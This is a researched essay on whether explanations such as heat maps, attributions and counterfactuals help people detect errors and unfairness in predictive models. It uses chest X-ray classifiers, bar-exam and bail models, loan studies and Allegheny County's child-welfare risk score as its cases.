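Even a clinician who gets all this right can wrongly conclude that the prediction is false. An elderly patient with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, even if the model predicted it for a bad reason. The clinician should set the prediction aside and rely on the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray. That may be hard after seeing a high rating for pneumonia, especially in cases that clinicians often get wrong without AI.

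The accuracy figures can't show which step failed. The low awareness of bias suggests that many clinicians never formed the right hypothesis, but confirming this would require asking them what they thought the colours meant and why they thought the bones were bright.

### Where, but not what or why

Two years before the *JAMA* study, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that heat maps could not do this job. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* describes their main example, a heat map for a pneumonia prediction that covers a large part of one lung. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch, which would be a good reason, or to the outline of the heart, or to "an inhuman feature, such as a particular pixel value or texture". A clinician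 can't tell which, and tends to assume that the model used whatever the clinician would have used, which usually favours the model.

The mathematics of Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map, supports this argument. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set it out for a widely used kind of neural network. Their network divides an X-ray into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and measures how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns appears in each cell. Every pattern has a weight for each diagnosis. Up to a scaling factor, the heat in the cell at position (u, v) is

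M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the strength of pattern k in that cell, and wₖ is the pattern's weight. Grad-CAM colours the cells where the sum is positive. Because the formula adds up all the patterns in a cell, the heat map doesn't show which of them mattered. A cell with a heat of 6 has the same colour whether a cloudy patch contributed 5 and the edge of a rib 1, or all 6 came from a texture that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves in its images.

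The *JAMA* study gave clinicians an easier test than the one Ghassemi and colleagues had in mind. The biased model's heat maps highlighted the wrong place, so clinicians didn't need to know which pattern mattered there. The study therefore doesn't directly test the claim that readers assume in the model's favour when a heat map doesn't show which pattern mattered. It does suggest that heat maps give little protection against a biased model even when the location alone should raise doubts.

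Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related criticism from Babic and colleagues. They say such after-the-fact explanations lead people to believe wrongly that they understand the model better, and call this "ersatz understanding".

Doctors who distrust AI may still be misled by its mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi described experiments with medical advice. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much. Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

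### Validation and the case for explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on rigorous validation instead of explanations for individual patients. Validation would work well for the biased pneumonia model, because comparing its predictions with the final diagnoses of patients over 80 would show that it predicted pneumonia for nearly all of them. But a single accuracy figure for patients of all ages might hide the fault, so someone has to think to check the results by age.

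Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept most of the criticism of heat maps. They agree that nobody can tell whether a model recognises the same thing in a highlighted area as a doctor does. They argue that this is mostly a problem with images, because a single pixel has no meaning. In health records, an explanation can name blood sugar or body mass index, and a clinician can judge whether these factors make sense. Named factors don't solve the problem completely, since some data scientists in the census experiment accepted the spike at age 38.

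Cinà and colleagues also reject the need to choose between validation and explanation. They want thorough validation for every model, but point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often include unrepresentative patients. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. This seems to be their strongest argument. Ghassemi largely agrees, having recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring models in the 2020 talk. A developer who saw the bright bones could test the model on patients of different ages, which a clinician with one patient to diagnose cannot do.

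The two sides disagree more about what clinicians can contribute. Cinà and colleagues think properly trained clinicians could notice and report faults in individual cases. They argue that researchers often misuse p-values, but nobody takes this as a reason to give up significance testing. The *JAMA* study is evidence against relying on clinicians without such training. It doesn't show how much training would help, but so many participants were unaware of bias that there was clearly room for improvement.

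The training would probably have to cover how models fail, because medical experience alone does not protect doctors enough against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, primary care doctors in another experiment resisted wrong advice.

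### Heat maps at a new hospital

A heat map could still help clinicians notice errors if it looked less plausible whenever the model was wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the positive findings were false, so there were many errors to detect.

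They measured plausibility by how much of the heat fell within the chest:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that this region covers

If 90% of the heat falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. Evenly spread heat gives 1. For one of the models, enrichment was typically between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false findings, and fewer than 3% of findings scored below 1. A doctor who rejected every finding with an obviously misplaced heat map would therefore have caught very few errors.

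The model's confidence identified false findings better than enrichment did, but only modestly well. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this model's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the hospital where the model had trained, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%. A rule combining enrichment with confidence, fitted at that hospital, detected errors in Hanoi less well than confidence alone. A hospital that adopts a model could not safely assume that plausible heat maps mean the same there as they did for the developer.

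One reason may be that this kind of heat map provides little evidence independent of the model's score for the diagnosis. Before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, the heat from all the cells adds up to that score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map in effect spreads the score over the image, so a confident false finding also produces strong heat somewhere, usually in the chest.

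No radiologist read the heat maps in this study, and enrichment is a crude measure. The chest region includes much of the spine, for example, so enrichment might have missed the fault in the *JAMA* study's age model. A radiologist could check the location more precisely, but couldn't tell from the heat map why the heat was in the wrong place. The model may have used the wrong evidence, or the heat map may inaccurately represent a sound decision. On a set of Stanford X-rays, with the better model, the hottest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, while other radiologists hit that area 88.8% of the time. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes an earlier comparison in which heat maps also consistently did worse than radiologists.

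### Text, boxes and moving images

According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues suggested that images might be a poor way to explain a model and that text might work better. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two. In that study, 85 doctors and medical students each checked an AI's suggested findings on 80 chest X-rays. The AI was right 70% of the time, and for each X-ray it gave a heat map, a short text, both or neither. However, text alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced this, and the combination was the most useful explanation.

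Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from whether it faithfully reflected the model. When the AI was wrong, explanations with many errors could alert participants to the mistake, but mostly correct ones misled them into agreeing. For example, a text explanation might accurately describe a shadow in the lower left lung but give the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find it correct and may then accept the diagnosis too.

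By this logic, the highlighted bones in the *JAMA* study should have alerted clinicians to the model's bias. The difference in tasks may explain why they didn't. Kayser and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's suggested finding was present and how much the explanation had helped them decide if the AI was right. These questions directed participants' attention to possible mistakes, whereas the clinicians in the *JAMA* study were asked to diagnose a patient.

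More precise location marks can also increase reliance on the AI. In an experiment with 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists, some saw boxes around the important areas of an X-ray and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes tended to agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate a good AI system, so the experiment shows how physicians respond to convincing explanations but not how well a real model can produce them. It had no group without explanations, and each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice.

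Counterfactuals can provide some of the information that heat maps leave out. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions, half of them false, once with three kinds of heat map and once with a short, looping counterfactual video that gradually removed whatever had led the model to its prediction. In some cases, the model had mistaken an implanted port (a small device for giving drugs) for a tumour-like mass. The port shrank in the video, so the radiologists could see what had caused the error.

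Overall, however, the videos did little to help the radiologists spot mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the videos than with the heat maps, while their confidence in incorrect ones barely changed (+0.04, not significant). The results were more promising for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for incorrect ones. Because only two radiologists took part, these results justify little more than a larger study.

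One of them also suspected that the model was using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the shortcut would often work for patients already being treated but could fail for those who still need treatment. Accuracy on past X-rays might hide this danger, much as the pneumonia records hid the danger to asthmatic patients.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people, mostly doctors, who rated heat maps as harder to understand than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5). They preferred a box combined with a written report, which scored 4.18. Even with that format, 32% of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were false, far more than a usable system would produce, so these error rates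 are a poor guide to normal practice.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had better results in several studies, though the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile". However, another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

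## Judging whether a bar-exam model is fair

Unfairness, like the pneumonia model's bias towards older patients, can be hard to see in a single case because it often lies in how a model treats one group of people compared with another.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether people would notice extreme discrimination in a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Their model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass, whatever their grades.

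The model is still 93.7% accurate on the records of about 20,000 candidates who took the exam in the 1990s. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8% of the candidates passed. The two figures also show that most of the Black men in the records passed, since predicting failure for a group instead of a pass lowers accuracy only when most of its members passed.

### True but irrelevant information

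The final sample was 83 crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks online. Each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The team randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the screen:

- Baseline (28 people) showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- Model (27 people) added statistics about the model's accuracy.
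- Everything (28 people) also added charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates from the past.

All the additions were true, but none helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The team chose them to mislead. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results but left out the model's predictions, which would have shown every Black man failing. The paper calls such material "trust junk", a term from earlier work on data visualization.

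People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also scored higher on the study's measure of over-reliance (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the baseline group. The middle group scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people commented on possible problems with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody in any group fully identified the rule, and only three people showed a partial understanding of it. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

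Many of these errors probably arose when people formed a hypothesis about how the model worked. The screen listed grades, family income and other facts about the candidate, so it was natural to assume that the model used them. One participant, a law student, correctly called the model unfair, but only because they mistakenly thought it relied on things like test scores and class rank.

The evidence on fairness ratings is weaker than the evidence on agreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on average, while the other two groups each averaged 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The paper's statement that extra information made people more likely to rate the model as "fair and unbiased" is therefore slightly too strong.

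The groups were also small, and the participants were not experts in judging such models. The charts and the similar candidates appeared together, so the study can't show which of them mattered, or whether the amount of information did. It also provides little evidence about ordinary attributions, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out importance scores for each factor, which would have pointed to race and gender.

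### What a table by group would show

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes individual fairness, which usually means treating similar people alike, from group fairness, which usually means some kind of equality between groups. An explanation of one decision may help with individual fairness, but it doesn't show how often the model passes or fails each group.

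For the bar-exam model, a table of predictions by race and gender together would have revealed the rule immediately, with 0% of Black men passing and 100% of everyone else. But someone would still have had to choose to combine the two. A table by gender alone would have shown a much smaller gap, because most of the men were not Black.

Unfairness is harder to spot when a model uses a stand-in factor, such as a postcode closely related to race. Suppose a model receives only a candidate's law-school grade and postcode. It predicts a pass for grades of at least 60 in the north of a city and at least 70 in the south. Group A lives mostly in the north and group B mostly in the south, but the two groups have equally good grades, and everyone with a grade of at least 60 actually passes the exam.

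| Group | Postcode | Candidates | Really passed | Predicted to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| A | South | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| B | North | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| B | South | 80 | 72 | 40 |
| A | Both | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| B | Both | 100 | 90 | 58 |

For a group B candidate from the south with a grade of 65, an accurate counterfactual is that a grade of 70 would have led to a predicted pass, which sounds like a reasonable standard. An attribution might show that the postcode counted against the candidate, but not that most people with that postcode belong to group B. A group A candidate with the same grade and postcode would get the same prediction, because the model never receives the candidate's group.

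The totals show the problem. The model wrongly predicts failure for 32 of the 90 successful candidates in group B, but for only 8 of the 90 in group A. Another measure is the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions:

parity = rate for the disadvantaged group / rate for the advantaged group = 0.58 / 0.82 ≈ 0.71

American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023). A low ratio could also reflect a real difference in how many people pass, but the real results in the invented example rule that out.

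A low attribution for a sensitive factor such as race does not guarantee equal outcomes across groups, though Deck and colleagues point out that some researchers have assumed it does. In the invented model, race has no attribution at all, yet outcomes differ between groups. Using a sensitive factor also does not always make outcomes less equal. Richer students can pay for training and retake an admission test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model might need to know a student's group to allow for that, though whether using such a factor is morally acceptable is a separate question.

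### Law students and a bail model

People with legal knowledge were still misled by explanations that left out race. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often chose previous time in jail and missed court dates, and most often ruled out race and gender.

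The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but ignoring jail time and missed court dates. They also wrote three explanations, each a set of simple rules that matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of test cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

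| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is very large. The students' written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Checking for race and gender was sensible, but it failed when the explanation left them out.

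An explanation can match a model's predictions but be unfaithful, giving the wrong reasons for them, because related factors can replace one another, as they did in the additive models' curves. For example, postcode and income together may be enough to replace race in an explanation.

The bar-exam study misled people with true statements, while the misleading bail explanations misdescribed how the model worked. The students who saw the bail model's real rules were hardly ever fooled, which supports Rudin's case for interpretable models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly argues that explanations added afterwards can't reliably certify a model's fairness when the auditor has no access to its inner workings.

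Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that students could spot the problem when allowed to ask about groups directly.

### When explanations expose bias

Many researchers expect explanations to make AI fairer. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types, such as that explanations help people report unfairness, find its source, or correct it. They found many of the claims vague and asked researchers to specify the method, the kind of fairness, and who is supposed to benefit. They also questioned the common aim of making people see a system as fairer. The extra information about the bar-exam model achieved that aim, at least for race, but a better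 aim is for people to see a system as fair only when it is.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) provides some of the better evidence that explanations can help. In the study, 160 crowdworkers rated the fairness of predictions about whether defendants in the Broward County records would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the original data, and half saw one trained on data processed to reduce racial bias.

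Some explanations described the whole model, either by showing the weight of each factor or by giving reoffending rates for different kinds of people. Others described one defendant's case, either by comparing the defendant with similar people or by giving counterfactuals. Each participant rated six predictions, including two that would have changed if the defendant's race alone had been different. People rated these two as less fair, and explanations of a single case generally made the difference clearer. A counterfactual could show directly that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white.

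This is consistent with the lesson of the postcode example. The counterfactual worked because race was one of the model's inputs and the unfairness was a difference in predictions for two otherwise identical people. Such cases were also rare. The team found 23 of them and 992 others, and deliberately showed the 23 more often than their share. Someone who checked six cases at random would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one.

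Fairness ratings also depended on participants' existing views about using race. About a third considered using race fair or neutral, and these participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. The evidence that counterfactuals best exposed bias in the original model became statistically significant only after the team accounted for these views.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants judged a loan model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Those who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28). This is probably because they saw more bias, since understanding no longer predicted trust once the analysis included perceived bias.

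Experiments supported this account. Adding exact values to a set of curves improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, increased perceived bias by 0.22 and reduced trust by 0.26. Trust rose by 0.44 when the team replaced the model with a fairer one, so people were not simply becoming suspicious of any model they understood.

Extra information lowered trust in the loan study but raised it in the bar-exam study, probably because the loan explanations showed how much the applicant's sex had affected the decision. Participants in the loan study also saw a man and a woman side by side who differed only in sex but received different decisions. This was a strong hint of bias, and reviewers might never see such a pair in ordinary work.

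The design of an explanation could also hide the model's bias. In another experiment, two groups saw charts explaining the same biased model, one simplified and the other with additional curves. The group that saw the additional curves perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although it understood the explanation almost as well.

However, people can perceive bias without having detected it. Some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because its factors included sex and age. People also trusted a model more when they believed it would give them a loan.

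### Noticing bias and correcting it

People who recognise unfairness may still not know which decisions to change. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, but one model's explanations highlighted gendered words and the other's highlighted job-related words. Participants considered the first model less fair, even though the outcomes for men and women were the same.

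Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points, but no more accurately. People tended to reject recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes, correct or not. This made the error rates for men and women more equal without helping people spot mistakes. With job-related words, people tended to reinforce the stereotypes, and the error rates became less equal.

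Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing bias and correcting it when 350 people reviewed loan applications with help from a biased model. In the cases they saw, the model approved 60% of men and 40% of women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, with women's colleges as a stand-in for gender.

Attributions helped people notice the bias when gender was on the chart, but not when the model relied on women's colleges. One participant explained a negative prediction for a woman's application by writing, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." In both conditions, people who saw attributions approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions, even when they could recognise the bias.

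The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the 80% test, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Among people who saw attributions and universities, this information made the bias easier to recognise and led them to approve more women, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Others still deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

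However, people who had both the attributions and the information about groups made decisions no more equal than those of people who had neither. The information about groups seems mainly to have undone the harm the attributions caused.

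## Child-welfare staff judging whether a risk score rests on acceptable grounds

A model can produce equal results for two groups and still rely on grounds that people find wrong, such as counting a parent's drug treatment against the family. A model's ethicality depends on whether a decent person could defend its grounds. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have faced this question since 2016, when the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county deliberately told them little about how the tool works, so they had to guess its grounds before they could judge them.

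### What the score predicts

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, but the county has discretion over many others. For those, the screener and supervisor see a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from a model that, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), estimates the probability that safety problems will be serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years.

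According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the first version used demographic details, earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history, public mental-health and addiction records, and use of public assistance. One model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. The second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped public-assistance data and added birth records. A score of 18 or more can trigger a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor can override this by giving written reasons.

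Even the highest score doesn't mean that removal is likely. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that children given the highest score, 20, by a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, had a 35% chance of removal within two years.

### What screeners knew and guessed

In July 2021, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the Allegheny hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. During the visits, the screeners took 32 calls and made a recommendation with the tool on seven of them, and two supervisors made 14 decisions.

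The workers had learned how to run the tool, but few could remember anyone telling them which factors it used or how much each one counted. The county publishes detailed documentation on its website but gave its own staff very little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Withholding the details did not entirely prevent this. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly.

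Workers studied the model by themselves. They made informal bets on what a score would be and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran the tool twice, once with a certain relative and once without, which is a way of making counterfactuals by hand. This can show that a relative's records raised the score, but not which record did. Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the documentation:

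| What workers thought raised the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports about the family | Raised it |
| More contact with public services | Raised it slightly for substance abuse, but lowered it slightly for neurotic disorders; ignored public assistance after November 2018 |
| More people in the report | Raised it for more parents, victims or alleged perpetrators, but lowered it for more children |
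| A younger alleged victim | Generally raised it |

The workers may still have been right that large families tend to score high. If the second version also showed only the highest score among a family's children, each additional child gave the family another chance of a high score.

Wrong guesses about what a model uses can lead to misplaced ethical objections. One supervisor complained that public assistance and past crimes were "the driving factor" for the score, when neither means that a child is in danger. The principle is reasonable, but the county had removed public assistance from the model more than two years earlier. Workers could also have failed to object to a factor because they didn't know the model used it. Some noticed that poor families and families from disadvantaged racial groups tended to get higher scores, but they couldn't tell whether the model used race and income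 themselves or related factors.

### Weighing the score against a family's circumstances

Workers mostly judged the model's grounds one family at a time. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and every report can raise the score. A screener who has talked to the people involved may recognise the reports as retaliation. In one case, the score seemed high because the report included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, they investigated despite a low score because a worrying relative was visiting, which the model could not take into account.

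One screener judged a parent's criminal record irrelevant because the parent had since had ten clean years and showed other signs of a new life. The screener was asking whether the record still signaled danger in this home, whereas the model used only the general relationship between such records and removals. The question is sensible, but a screener can get the answer wrong, and the researchers did not follow the families to check.

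Some workers objected to the prediction itself because they wanted to know whether a child was safe now, not what might happen in two years. One pointed out that the agency's involvement inevitably raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove children. If the agency has investigated some kinds of families more readily than others, the model's scores may reflect this as well as real differences in danger.

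Workers did not always act on their objections. An analytics team held monthly meetings about overrides of mandatory investigations, and several workers felt pressure not to override too often. Some said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one in front of them because the score was high, though below the level that makes an investigation mandatory. Agreement with the score is therefore poor evidence that workers accept its grounds.

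The Colorado workers were less deferential. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports, some of which came with a score, and found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score. When the teams disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. They may often have been right, but workers nearly always have information that the model lacks, so they could use the same argument to dismiss almost any score.

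### When the displayed score was wrong

A technical fault in the first version of Allegheny's tool provided a rough test of workers' judgement. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some factors, so workers were sometimes shown the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017.

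Workers often noticed danger that the displayed score did not reflect. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second.

Workers were not as good at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. The "correct" score is only what the model would have shown without the fault, so matching it does not prove that a worker judged the family correctly. The figures on services are better evidence, although they also depend on the agency's decisions.

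Workers could still see the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the values behind the score might have exposed the zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped reading the records.

### Racial gaps with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county later supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The revised shares of children investigated are:

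| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The original paper put the first two gaps at 20 and 9 points. Both versions support its claim that workers' decisions were less unequal than the score alone would have been. But the workers' gap was hardly smaller than the gap before the tool, so they mainly kept the score from widening it. The size of the contrast also depends on the cut-off of 15. In the original data, nearly every other cut-off from 10 to 20 gave a smaller gap for the score alone, though it was always larger than the workers' gap.

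Judgements about individual factors may explain part of the difference. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term from ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. If Black parents in the records more often have old convictions, ignoring them narrows the gap even when the worker isn't thinking about race.

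A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since one group of children may need more protection. Stapleton and colleagues also no longer draw a conclusion about whether the score alone is more accurate than workers. The original analysis found it 4.5 percentage points more accurate, while the revised one found it 2 points less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Both analyses measure accuracy against later removals and repeat reports, but an investigation itself changes the chance of each.

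In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, giving workers access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Showing screeners the factors

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave screeners in another Colorado county the kind of information the Allegheny workers lacked. The researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors on a regression model that used 461 factors and also produced a score from 1 to 20. One of the four authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the team that developed the Allegheny tool.

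In a practice session where they saw only the score, the screeners tended to ignore it when it contradicted their own judgment. They asked for the reasons behind each score and the importance of each factor. They also wanted to know what changes would reduce a child's risk, but the model had learned correlations, which could not show this.

The team designed five displays. One showed similar past cases, which the screeners did not want to see while making decisions, because judging a family by its resemblance to another can lead to bias. Thirteen screeners then tested the other displays in 73 case reviews, which used real descriptions of allegations but artificial data for the factors. They called a list of attributions helpful in 91.8% of reviews, compared with 20.5% for charts of past cases and 16.4% for a tool that let them change a factor and see the new score.

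Feedback from these screeners and from 12 non-experts led to several changes:

- The list had shown more than 400 factors, many with almost no effect. The new version showed ten unless the user asked for more.
- A child's age had appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, sometimes with seemingly contradictory attributions. The team combined them and added up their contributions.
- "Child has siblings: False" became "Child does not have siblings".

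The team had also avoided the terms "positive" and "negative", because a positive contribution meant more danger to the child. It used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", but these suggest that the factors cause or prevent harm. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score and couldn't imagine that this was protective. The doubt was justified, but a more plausible factor with the same label might not have raised any.

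Screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. They tended to disregard scores they thought were wrong, and they showed almost no interest in how the model worked in general. The study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

### What makes a factor acceptable

As with the loan applicant's postcode, an attribution can show that a parent's addiction treatment raised the score, but not whether it should have. One screener may think a parent who seeks help deserves credit, while another may think the danger of a relapse matters more when the child is a baby.

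Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied how people make such judgements. They surveyed 576 people about factors that a model might use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and proposed eight considerations:

- Is the information reliable?
- Is it relevant to the decision?
- Is it private?
- Did the person have control over it?
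- Does it cause the predicted outcome?
- Could using it create a vicious circle?
- Could using it make outcomes less equal between groups?
- Is it a result of belonging to a group defined by something like race or sex?

The researchers could use a person's answers about these considerations to predict, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would consider a factor fair to use. Yet people disagreed considerably about which factors were fair. Together, these results suggest that people often weigh the considerations similarly but disagree about whether the considerations apply to a particular factor.

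Evidence can settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could check whether addiction treatment records are accurate, whether they predict harm to children, and whether parents avoid treatment for fear of an investigation, which could put their children at greater risk. Public records may also miss families who pay for treatment privately. But even complete answers would not determine how far a county may intrude on a family's privacy to protect a child. Much of the research on what people consider fair in algorithmic decisions also comes from the United States, where 23 of the 39 studies reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) took place.

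### The county's defence and its critics

The county defends the tool mainly as an improvement on what came before. Its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an independent ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. This argument is serious because a child can die if a case is missed, but it does not show that every factor is acceptable. A model could be accurate partly because it uses information that the county has no right to use in this way.

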